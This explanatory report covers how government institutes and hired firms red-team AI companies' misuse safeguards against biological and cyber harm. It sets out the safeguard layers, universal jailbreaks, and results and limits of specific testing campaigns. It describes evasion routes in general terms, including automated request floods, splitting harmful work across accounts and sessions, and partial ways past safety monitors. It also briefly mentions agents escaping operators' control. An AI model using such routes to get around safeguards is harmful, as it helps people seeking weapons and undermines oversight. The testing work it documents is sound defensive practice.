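# Government and contractor red-teaming of AI companies' deployed safeguards

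## What outside testers are asked to break, and who they are

AI companies protect their strongest models with misuse safeguards, defences meant to stop users from getting help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Specialist firms and government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), try to break these safeguards with the company's permission and report what they find.

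In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model three weeks before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version, with some defences switched off, rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then sent SecureBio an updated version, which refused all of them.

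An ordinary user would probably never have encountered this fault, because versions with OpenAI's full production safeguards refused the same task throughout the assessment. SecureBio had found a weakness in one of several layers, and how much that matters depends on what the other layers do.

### The layers of a safeguard stack

Protections vary from company to company. A useful one to follow is the stack that OpenAI built around GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model above, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes each layer. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

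The first safeguard is the model's own refusal training. Developers train the model on examples of prohibited requests, including attempts to trick it, until it reliably declines them. On OpenAI's own test set of severe biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses, against 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI also trained in a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky. Later models can lose these gains. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI admitted to regressions in GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to attack and adjusted the refusal boundary to compensate.

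Testers are also asked to break classifiers, separate models that label prompts or answers as harmful and can trigger a block. OpenAI runs a fast topical classifier over every conversation, which checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs an activation classifier, which reads patterns in the model's internal computations while the model writes its answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains new activation classifiers for each one. A good test result on an earlier model is therefore weaker evidence about a new one than it might seem.

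The classifiers pass flagged content to the safety monitor, a reasoning model that classifies answers by threat category, if any, and blocks the high-risk ones. The monitor is stricter than the refusal training, because it also blocks some dual-use help (help that serves both legitimate and harmful ends) that the model alone would give, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws. Vetted researchers can apply for programmes that relax some of these blocks. OpenAI plans for the threat of compromised trusted accounts, so these programmes are another possible way for attackers to get around the safeguards.

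Account enforcement is the slowest layer, and it focuses more on the user than on any single answer. An account that trips the safeguards often enough may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, direct its owner to a vetted-access programme, or ban it. The company calls enforcement a coarse tool because plenty of legitimate security work looks suspicious. Enforcement does little to stop the first bad answer, but it hinders an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, so a tester who works with it switched off has an easier job than a real attacker would.

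How much stacking layers helps depends heavily on whether they fail independently. An attack that gets past each of three layers one time in ten, for example, would get past all three one time in a thousand if the failures were independent. If the same trick worked on the model, the classifier and the monitor, the figure would be back near one in ten. OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. An outside tester can check whether this worked by attacking the layers one at a time and then together, much as SecureBio compared versions with and without the classifiers.

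A full safeguard stack makes mistakes in both directions even without an attacker. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, on a set of biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The 17% or so that it should have refused but didn't are not all dangerous. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers that get through can vary a good deal in risk.

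### Bypasses, and why testers want universal ones

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military and security exercises. Red teams testing AI safeguards look for bypasses, more often called jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to help with requests its safeguards should refuse. Some work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

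Testers put most of their effort into universal jailbreaks because people expect severe harm to require help with many steps. OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models describes severe harm as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with barriers placed along the whole chain. The GPT-6 Astra card applies this to biology. OpenAI worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

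A universal jailbreak reduces the attacker's work because the same bypass can be reused. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a bypass takes ten hours and a project needs forty answers that the safeguards ought to block. Finding a new bypass for each answer would take four hundred hours, and each attempt would risk a ban. Finding one reusable bypass would take ten hours, however many answers the project needs. Once one skilled person finds it, many unskilled people can use it.

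OpenAI presents the need for repeated troubleshooting as a hypothesis, which is more convincing for a novice in a laboratory than for a competent hacker who is missing one piece. The company seems to agree, since for cybersecurity it also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm. A user can also get around safeguards without a universal jailbreak, by splitting a harmful job into individually permissible pieces and spreading them over several sessions, accounts and products. A team that looks only for a universal jailbreak could miss this.

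Red teams are expected to get through eventually, so the informative result is usually how much effort it took. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and that it aims to make them hard to find. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for them. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that in UK AISI's testing, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, against ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that companies had defended most strongly against the harms they feared most. His team still broke every system it tried. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported the same conclusion from the institute's Frontier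 AI Trends Report that December.

Testers need a baseline to interpret their results, usually a helpful-only model, which is a version with its refusal training removed or never applied. If a tester gets past the safeguards and the answer is poor, comparing it with the helpful-only model's answer shows whether the bypass damaged the model's performance or the model never knew the answer. When UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AISI team helpful-only variants and much other access that ordinary users don't get.

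### Safeguard evaluations and capability evaluations

Testers also use helpful-only models in capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. People often confuse these with safeguard evaluations, which measure how well the defences withstand attack. The same institute can publish both in the same week, under similar headlines.

UK AISI's Zero Energy test is a capability evaluation. The institute built a simulated company network with the help of the security firm SpecterOps, hardened it, and told models to gain administrative control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI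 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute called the findings a lower bound on what the models can do. The institute had the models' safeguards disabled, so the test did not measure whether a member of the public could get the released product to attack a network.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI's attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker with more money or patience might succeed.

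The capability result indicates how much effort the safeguards should withstand, and the safeguard result measures how much they do withstand, so neither means much alone. A weak safeguard is an embarrassment on a model that cannot do anything dangerous, but it is an emergency, or close to one, on a model that can take over hardened networks for $168. OpenAI's rules also tie safeguards to capability. GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so the company strengthened its cyber safeguards.

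### Who does the testing

The larger companies use all three kinds of outside testers: government institutes, outside experts and participants in bounty programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists all three among its arrangements.

The best-known outside testers are government institutes. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, and US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They can bring in government specialists on weapons and cyber attack, and they have mostly gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the developers.

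Developers hire outside firms and experts to test their models. OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations, some with experience from earlier launches, to test GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It reported that none of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Subject specialists test narrower questions, such as whether a model's answers on a sensitive topic comply with the developer's usage policy.

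Bounty participants are members of the public or invited researchers who earn a reward for each qualifying weakness they find. Anthropic runs its scheme through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and part of it covers flaws in the classifiers.

### How the testing began

Government testing of this kind is only a few years old. The British government founded the UK institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and named it the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024, according to AISI's progress reports, the institute had begun testing models before their release. In April it signed a partnership with the new US AI Safety Institute to test models jointly and share access, findings and staff.

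AISI published the first safeguard results on 20 May 2024, from what it called a baseline exercise run that April on publicly available models. It examined five large language models from major developers, which it did not name, and reported safeguard results for four. Its staff asked each model harmful questions, some from a public benchmark and some they had written themselves, first plainly and then with one simple attack per model. They graded whether the model complied. They also checked whether it still answered harmless questions on similar subjects correctly under the attack, since a bypass that badly degrades the model's abilities is less worrying.

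When asked directly, most models complied with few of the questions, though one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private set. Under attack, every model complied at least once in five tries on almost every question, and AISI saw no substantial drop in correctness. The attacks were basic and used only the ordinary interface available to any paying developer.

The institute acknowledged that these results had limits. A handful of simple attacks on anonymous models could show that safeguards were weak but not which layer had failed, and the institute listed the other layers of defence as future work. It gave each developer detailed findings. The same post reported mixed capability results. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They were much weaker on cyber tasks, solving simple challenges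 aimed at high-school students but struggling with university-level ones. For cyber attacks, at least, weak safeguards mattered less in 2024 than they would have two years later.

In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The two governments then published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

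The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Their work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and that year it produced the most detailed public accounts so far of governments attacking a company's safeguards.

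## Arranging a test: agreements, legal powers and scope

In Britain and the United States, government testers can attack an unreleased model only with its developer's permission, so the two sides negotiate terms first. Some terms that seem administrative largely determine what the results mean.

### What the two sides settle first

The most basic term of an agreement is the exact version of the model to be tested. The early version that SecureBio tested in 2026 rarely refused one kind of request, while the updated version refused every time. Testing an early version with its classifiers off measures the refusal training but shows little about the product that goes on sale. Ideally, testers get the exact combination of model, classifiers and settings that will launch. Developers often keep adjusting that combination until the last week, so a sensible agreement records which safeguard layers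 are switched on and commits the developer to report later changes. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that the two institutes tested several successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. Repeated testing tells a developer much more than a single test because each round shows whether the last repair worked.

The parties also choose which harms to test. A clean result on biological weapons is almost no evidence about hacking, because companies train separate classifiers for each and defend some subjects harder than others. The word "safeguard" can also refer to different kinds of protection. Whittaker describes two government tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate websites for its user. UK AISI tried to get forbidden biological help from it, while US CAISI looked for ways an outsider could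 take control of someone else's session. Only UK AISI's test covered misuse safeguards, where the attacker is the user.

The testers and the developer also have to choose who writes the prohibited requests. If the developer supplies them, scoring is easy because everyone agrees that the model should refuse each one, and the testers can compare their figures with the company's own. But the developer has probably trained its defences on very similar requests. Suppose its system blocks 98 of 100 requests from the pool it used for training, but only 80 of 100 new requests that the testers write on the same subjects. Real attackers write their own requests, so the second figure better indicates how the system would perform against them.

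If the testers write all the requests, they may include some that the developer never meant to refuse. SecureBio thought GPT-6 Astra should have refused some requests that it answered, and some of those cases may reflect disagreement about what the model should refuse rather than a failure of its safeguards. The best arrangement is probably for both sides to agree on a written definition of the prohibited subject, and for the testers to write requests within it and keep some back until the end. The testers can then use the unseen requests in the retest, in case the developer has patched only the examples it was shown.

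The request set also determines what counts as a universal jailbreak. A bypass that works on ten versions of the same question shows much less than one that works on ten different steps of a dangerous project. Readers cannot tell whether two teams mean the same thing by "a universal jailbreak" unless each team publishes how many requests the bypass had to pass and how much those requests varied.

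The time an agreement allows matters a great deal because testers usually get through eventually. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The New York Times reported that UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the agreement had allowed only five, the team might have reported that the safeguards held. Results also depend on the tools testers can use. The newspaper watched the team fail with hand-written requests about anthrax, then succeed after an algorithm sent the system thousands of automated ones. An agreement that capped the number of requests, or left account bans switched on, could have produced a much better score for the same defences. "No bypass found" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hours, the number of testers and the limits on their requests.

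Finally, the parties decide who may publish the results and whether the developer sees the text first. If they wait until testing is done, either side's position may depend on whether it likes the results.

### Which laws and agreements can require a test

UK AISI has no regulatory power. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements, which allow safeguard tests but don't require any company to accept one. Until September 2026, the arrangement worked smoothly enough that people could overlook how much it depended on companies' cooperation.

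That month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request, and that the aim was to make sure the models were secure before partners got them. The institute already had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, its director told a parliamentary committee, and Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

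The administration soon reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and testing safeguards. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him on relying on other countries' technology: "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." A foreign government could interrupt Britain's testing with a request to two companies. Even a short delay matters, because if an American review comes first and the release date doesn't change, the British testers have fewer hours to work.

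American testing also began with voluntary agreements, which the US institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for public reporting of results.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route led by other agencies. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They need only consult the Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's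 parent body.

The order sets out a process in stages:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with other officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
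4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early.

The window comes before release to trusted partners, though some summaries describe it, slightly wrongly, as 30 days before general release. These partners may receive a model well before the public does, so the government could be looking at quite an unfinished product.

The order does not compel a safeguard test. Its benchmark evaluates only a model's capability for cyber attack, so a model with weak defences against biological misuse could go through the whole process without anyone noticing. By its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. At most, it permits agencies that receive a model to attack its safeguards if the developer agrees. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes a more favourable view, calling the scheme voluntary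 in form but significant for the institutions it builds. That may prove right, since a company that wants government customers has reasons to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that gaps could remain if large developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from the developers, although the extra step would take time. Outsiders cannot easily judge the current arrangement because its text has been withheld. The White House finalised the voluntary framework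 by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In June the US government used an export control directive to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a reported bypass. It could therefore stop a company from offering a model, even though it had no general power to make the company submit it for testing first.

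The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 relies on the companies to check themselves. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The internal controls they described mostly concern models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could also attack misuse safeguards, for example by trying to jailbreak a model, but none of the announced milestones requires it.

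Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him. Evaluators inside a company could see far more than a visiting team and could keep testing after a release. But developers can still limit evaluators' access or dispense with them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted in November.

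The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsion. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, one that performs a wide range of tasks, or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can use this power when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses what to examine, so an evaluation need not include a test of safeguards. The Act separately requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which their own staff may do. A voluntary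 code of practice also commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions.

US state laws have so far focused largely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework partly to satisfy the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

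A federal bill could change this. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft, released in June, that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that the draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes mandatory independent audits of leading developers. But an audit differs from a safeguard test, because an auditor may only check that a company followed its own written procedures, even if those procedures are weak. To require safeguard tests, the law would have to specify that somebody attacks the system, for how long and with what access.

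### The British and American institutes

The two government institutes have similar origins but very unequal resources. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI had roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. US CAISI was to receive about $10 million that year.

Those two amounts cover different periods, because the British figure is a total over several years. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts the British annual budget at about £66 million. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, that is about $88 million, or nearly nine times the American budget. The Associated Press, using its own figures, put it at about eight times.

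Skilled red-teamers are expensive. UK AISI pays its specialists up to £145,000 a year, and some of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. Its team of 100 also covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people and much else, so the red team that attacks safeguards is only part of it. According to the New York Times, UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, which makes weaknesses harder to explain than to find.

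UK AISI's mandate has been steadier than US CAISI's. It studies severe risks from advanced AI, shares findings with developers and security agencies, and publishes some of its work. CAISI's role has shrunk in some respects and become less clear in others. The Center for AI Safety wrote that, after the June order spread testing among several security agencies, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Associated Press reported that CAISI hired and fired a director within days in April, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

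The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now bias the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect political bias if the centre publishes nothing.

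The American centre still matters as a tester. In July 2026 AISI and the centre published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices drew partly on the centre's experience of testing leading models and their safeguards. The centre can also work more easily with American agencies that hold weapons secrets, which matters more than budget for some questions.

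### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Few people outside government can say which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and those who can are mostly forbidden to explain why. This third kind of government testing is narrower than what the two institutes do and more closely tied to fixing the safeguards.

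NNSA staff attacked Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. Because the test prompts were synthetic, the agency could keep its classified material and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.

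In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all queries correctly. These results are good, but they depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. For all three figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been concerning, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. If the set held 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 nearly half the time.

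A small error rate matters more once the classifier runs on real traffic. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw a mild form of this when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

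The 94.8% also measures detection of fairly direct requests. Anthropic does not describe the synthetic prompts as attempts to disguise anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a determined attacker. Encouragingly, the classifier once caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was live. But that was routine testing by company staff, and it is a poor substitute for a second year of NNSA attacks on the finished defence.

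The partnership was also voluntary and does not oblige other developers to follow. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build the same defence with the NNSA. The method suits subjects where the government knows much more than the company. It would probably add less in cybersecurity, where AI companies and other private firms employ many of the experts.

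### Which developers have agreed to be tested

Coverage depends on which companies have chosen to sign. The public record of agreements that bear on safeguards is uneven:

| Developer | Agreements on record | Do they cover safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US CAISI (August 2024), UK AISI, the NNSA | Yes. Both institutes attacked its classifiers in 2025 |
| OpenAI | US CAISI (August 2024), UK AISI | Yes. UK AISI attacked its biological safeguards in 2025 |
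| Microsoft | UK AISI (May 2026) | Yes. The announcement names safeguard testing |
| Google DeepMind | UK AISI (research memorandum, December 2025) | In practice. The minister mentioned safeguards when he announced the tests that included Gemini 4 Argon |
| ElevenLabs, a voice AI company | UK AISI (February 2026) | Unclear. The partnership covers the security of voice systems |
| Meta, Nvidia, xAI | UK AISI has announced none | No, as far as the British institute is concerned |

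The last row matters because xAI's Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak. But the other was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google had signed a memorandum with the British institute by then. A signed agreement shows that testers can get access, but the company may still take a long time to fix what they find, or decide that a fix would cause too many refusals.

Testers can do some work without an agreement. UK AISI ran its 2024 baseline exercise through the ordinary public interface. Governments can also examine a model whose developer has released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. An agreement gives testers access before release and to parts of the system that the public never sees. It can also prevent their accounts from being banned during the test.

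## Hired firms, expert networks and bounties

Developers also pay private testers to attack their safeguards. They can hire a specialist firm, recruit individual experts, or offer a prize to anyone who bypasses the safeguards. OpenAI reported that over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours testing GPT-5, released in August 2025, on subjects from bioweapons to planning violent attacks.

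### Who the testers are and what they sell

Much of the public detail about this market comes from OpenAI, which describes its outside campaigns in its system cards. *Early access for safety testing* lists OpenAI's Red Teaming Network separately from third-party testing organisations and the government institutes. The network is a pool of individual specialists whom OpenAI calls on for particular campaigns. OpenAI designs the campaign and scores the results, whereas a firm usually brings its own methods.

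FAR.AI, the non-profit that estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, worked on at least two OpenAI launches in 2025. It supplied skilled attackers for a fixed number of hours and reported which layers of the defence failed. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online arena where people compete to jailbreak models, and has a platform, Shade, that generates attacks automatically. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, using more than 70 of its own experts and nearly a million automated conversations across 18 kinds of harm. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is only loosely an outside tester.

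Several better-known firms mostly test models' abilities and behaviour rather than safeguards. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) as testers of its o3 model in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). METR measures how long a task a model can complete alone, Apollo looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Hired testers also bring risks. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment used in Irregular's work had let models reach the public internet.

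Some firms test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, eight people from SecureBio used a helpful-only version to test the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Two of the firm's virologists also spent about ten hours probing which risky questions the model would answer. Signature Science, which specialises in national security and the life sciences, had its experts test whether a version without safeguards could help design new biological threats. A system card can therefore list half a dozen outside partners when only one or two of them attacked the safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 cards, the clearest safeguard results came from FAR.AI and Gray Swan.

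OpenAI has since become less open about who tests its safeguards. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes outside campaigns against the company's biology and cyber safeguards without identifying who ran them. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.6 in July. Without names, readers can't check a firm's record or find out what else it does for the developer.

### Sixteen biologists and ChatGPT agent

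OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" biological capability, as a precaution, so its biological safeguards had to work from the first day.

OpenAI recruited 16 people from the Red Teaming Network for the main outside campaign, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety and experience in earlier biosafety campaigns. They used a pre-release version of the website, with refusal training and early versions of the classifier and safety monitor in place. Each tester chose a scoring rubric based on a route to a biological weapon and tried to get the highest-scoring answers possible. A subject expert then guided the scoring.

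The testers sent OpenAI 179 submissions. They believed 110 showed unsafe behaviour and thought the other 69 were safe but deserved a second look, including 25 where the model seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen of the 179, about 9%, crossed OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. VentureBeat reported the 110 but left out the other 69, and mistakenly credited the 16 biologists with 40 hours of testing that FAR.AI did.

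OpenAI says it either fixed each of the 16 cases before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. The cases it fixed were safeguard failures, while the cases it allowed were disagreements about what the policy should prohibit. If 12 of the 16 were disagreements, only four were safeguard failures, though some experts might then have reason to object to the policy.

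OpenAI used the same campaign to test account enforcement. For two days it ran the testers' traffic through its ordinary enforcement process, which flagged every active tester for human review, and staff then banned them all. This is decent evidence that the company notices people who repeatedly ask about biological weapons from one account. It doesn't show much about whether the company would catch a patient attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, which *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes as the more likely problem.

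In a second campaign, OpenAI paid a vendor to recruit contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on making biological weapons, one using only ordinary search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about the toxin abrin, scores averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

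These results are mildly reassuring. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. The contractors also poorly represented attackers who have bought or copied a working bypass. The study measured what the product gives an inexperienced person who has had a day or more to get used to it.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the defence but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so one failure there could undermine the rest of the defence. Even so, FAR.AI thought ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

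Forty hours is only one person's working week, so a longer test might have fully bypassed the safeguards. UK AISI, which had much more access to the system's inner workings, found seven universal attacks during the same preparations.

Outside opinion on the campaign was divided. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the detailed system card and the extensive outside testing as practices for other developers to copy. AI Lab Watch replied, in effect, that the published numbers apply to a system that no longer exists, because OpenAI fixed the holes the testers found. Nobody outside could therefore tell how hard it would be to find the next one. A retest by people at least as skilled as those who found the first holes would answer this.

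### What hours bought in the GPT-5 campaigns

GPT-5 came out a few weeks later with largely the same safeguards, and OpenAI published more about the effort involved. The three biology campaigns below used individually contracted experts, a firm and a crowd on the same model, so they can be compared.

OpenAI contracted 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks through the API. Half had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models this way, and OpenAI chose the other half for their background in computational biology. They worked for ten days and shared discoveries in a chat channel. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or one for every 8.2 hours of work.

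Most of the 46 reports contained some prohibited material. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information that would be useful for developing a biological weapon, and says the safety monitor would have blocked all three. A news story could therefore accurately report that the campaign took about eight hours per jailbreak, that it took about 127 hours per useful jailbreak, or that it had no complete success. When reading such a story, it helps to know which layers the "jailbreak" got past and who judged the answer.

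FAR.AI had 80 hours over one week, twice as long as it had for ChatGPT agent. It found several partial vulnerabilities and one possible way past the monitoring system, though that method produced much worse answers. It found no attack that beat every layer and still produced good answers. UK AISI used inside information to find an attack that got past every layer. FAR.AI also described brittle parts of the system, and OpenAI said it would fix some of them after release.

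Participants in Gray Swan's arena made 28,367 attempts against ten biological weapons rubrics and submitted 277 high-quality reports, a success rate of 0.98%. The system blocked participants once every four messages on average. OpenAI sorted the successful attacks into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of those 60, and OpenAI attributed the other two to grading mistakes.

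The sample of 58 genuine cases can't by itself rule out a small failure rate. If the monitor missed 5% of such attacks, a random sample of 58 would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. A 5% miss rate would matter with hundreds more people attacking after launch. OpenAI could have reduced the uncertainty with little effort by running all 277 reports through the monitor.

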